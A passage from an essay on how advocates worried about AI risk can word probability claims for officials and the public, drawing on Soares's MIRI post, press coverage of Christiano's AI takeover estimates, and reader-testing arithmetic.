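Writers are poor judges of how readers will understand their probability words. Teigen notes that several organizations have official scales that assign a range of numbers to words such as "likely", but rarely test them on readers. When researchers test these scales, they often find large gaps between the official meanings and people's answers. In one study, people translated "not certain" into numbers ranging from 5% to 70%.

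To test a warning about AI, the advocate could show it to people from the audience she wants to reach, take it away, and ask:

- What probability do you think the author would give?
- Could the author believe that the risk is much higher than the lowest figure in the text?
- Which measures do you think the author supports?

If most readers of version 2 answer the first question with 5%, the wording has failed, even if it looks clear to her. Asking them "Is this clear?" would be less useful, because someone who has confidently misread a sentence will say yes.

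A small test can find a common mistake. If one reader in five misreads the text, the chance that at least one of ten readers does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Comparing two versions takes more readers. A test needs about 95 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misreading from 50% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. An organization that plans to send a report to every member of a legislature can easily run a test of that size. It should also test the headline and the summary by themselves, since many people will read nothing else.

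### Stating one's full view instead

Nate Soares would rather that people who are very worried about AI stop making modest cases. In his 2025 post for MIRI, he describes a dinner at which he encouraged other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity after a process that could begin within three years.

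Soares also thinks that modest proposals can arouse suspicion. SB 1047 was a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he had advised some of its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect established companies from competition, because they doubted that people who really expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.

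His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential readers weren't put off by a blunt case, but not that a modest case would have done worse, because nobody gave comparable readers a modest version.

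In the discussion below the MIRI post, Soares objects specifically to saying "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can say it honestly. He also distinguishes frankness from rudeness, and would be happy for a speaker to tell a senator that the senator doesn't have to agree. So his advice counts against the bare "at least 5%" but allows version 2 or 3.

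One commenter objected that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to their audience, because listeners may feel stupid or think the speaker is an ideologue. The commenter prefers to state the concern plainly and say which parts are harder to accept. Another noticed that Soares's good examples were all "I" statements, such as "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", which leave listeners free to disagree, while his bad ones pressed them to agree. A bounding argument can also sound coercive, since it is meant to show that even a skeptic has to accept the conclusion.

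### A "high risk" within three years

Paul Christiano gave a prominent example of the direct approach in November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Listeners could have taken "high" to mean almost any number, but Christiano added that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might slow development.

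A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers press ahead without serious precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for himself rather than for the board.

Journalists still changed what Christiano had said. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted the "high risk" without the coin flip, so readers had to guess what "high" meant. The line under Wells's headline said that AI "will probably kill most of us", which goes further than the words Wells quotes. Christiano had put even odds on a takeover only if development continued at full speed, and had called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die as a result.

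Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned a comparison, that the risk is more like 10% than 1%, into an estimate. A risk of 4% also fits that comparison if one compares ratios, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. "About 10%" is still a natural reading, and the article prints the board member's exact words. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) also reported a flat 10%, but explained that the figure near 50% depended on what the companies do.

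So people can misreport a full view as well as a bound. But a reader of any of these articles would still have learned that Christiano was extremely worried. If he had said only that the risk was "at least 1%", which is consistent with everything he told Patel, a reader could easily have missed how worried he was.

### The costs of a high number

If an advocate starts with an estimate of 30%, a listener who thinks only cranks put the risk that high may stop listening before he hears the argument for 5%. Soares's experience suggests that advocates overestimate this danger, at least with some officials, but nobody has measured how often listeners react this way.

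Listeners also have to trust the advocate more when the estimate is high. A listener can check a bounding argument one premise at a time, although he may have to take the advocate's word for an input like the one-in-eight chance of failure. He can't do this with a best estimate that combines years of reading and many hard-to-explain judgments. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" because he is among the most respected and qualified researchers in the field. An unknown advocate giving the same figures could not expect that response.

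Events can also count against a high estimate much more quickly than against a low bound. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover within three years of full-speed development at 50%, and another puts it at 2%. If the three years pass without a takeover, the evidence favors the second person's estimate by about two to one, because that outcome was 98% likely on the second estimate and 50% likely on the first. A speaker who had claimed only "at least 5%" would lose almost no credibility. A high estimate is therefore more informative to the audience, but it puts the speaker's reputation at greater risk.

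### Choosing for the audience and the decision

| Situation | What to say | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| A skeptical official is deciding on a cheap measure, such as safety testing | The best estimate, then the bound and its concessions | Arithmetic shows that the bound is enough; it is a judgment that he will keep listening after "30%" |
| A government is deciding how much to spend, or whether to halt development | The best estimate, with a low and a high figure | Arithmetic: a bound of 5% can't meet a 20% threshold for a halt |
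| An official is comparing AI with other dangers | Best estimates for all of them | Arithmetic, and regulatory practice |
| The public will hear the claim through the news | The best estimate and any condition on it, in one short sentence | Judgment, supported by the coverage of Christiano |
| The audience already trusts the speaker | Her full view, followed by her reasons | Judgment |

The regulatory practice in the third row comes from ONR's 2026 draft, which compares nuclear risks with the levels of risk that society tolerates in other industries. Those levels are based on actual industrial data, so ONR asks for realistic estimates of nuclear risk too.

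The hardest case is an advocate who wants only safety testing and has good reason to think that "30%" would make her audience dismiss her. She can use version 1, which leaves out the number but makes clear that she doesn't believe the assumptions behind the 5%. If the official asks what she really thinks, she should tell him. He may well learn it later from an interview or a colleague, and if he feels that she hid it, he will have a reason to discount her next warning.
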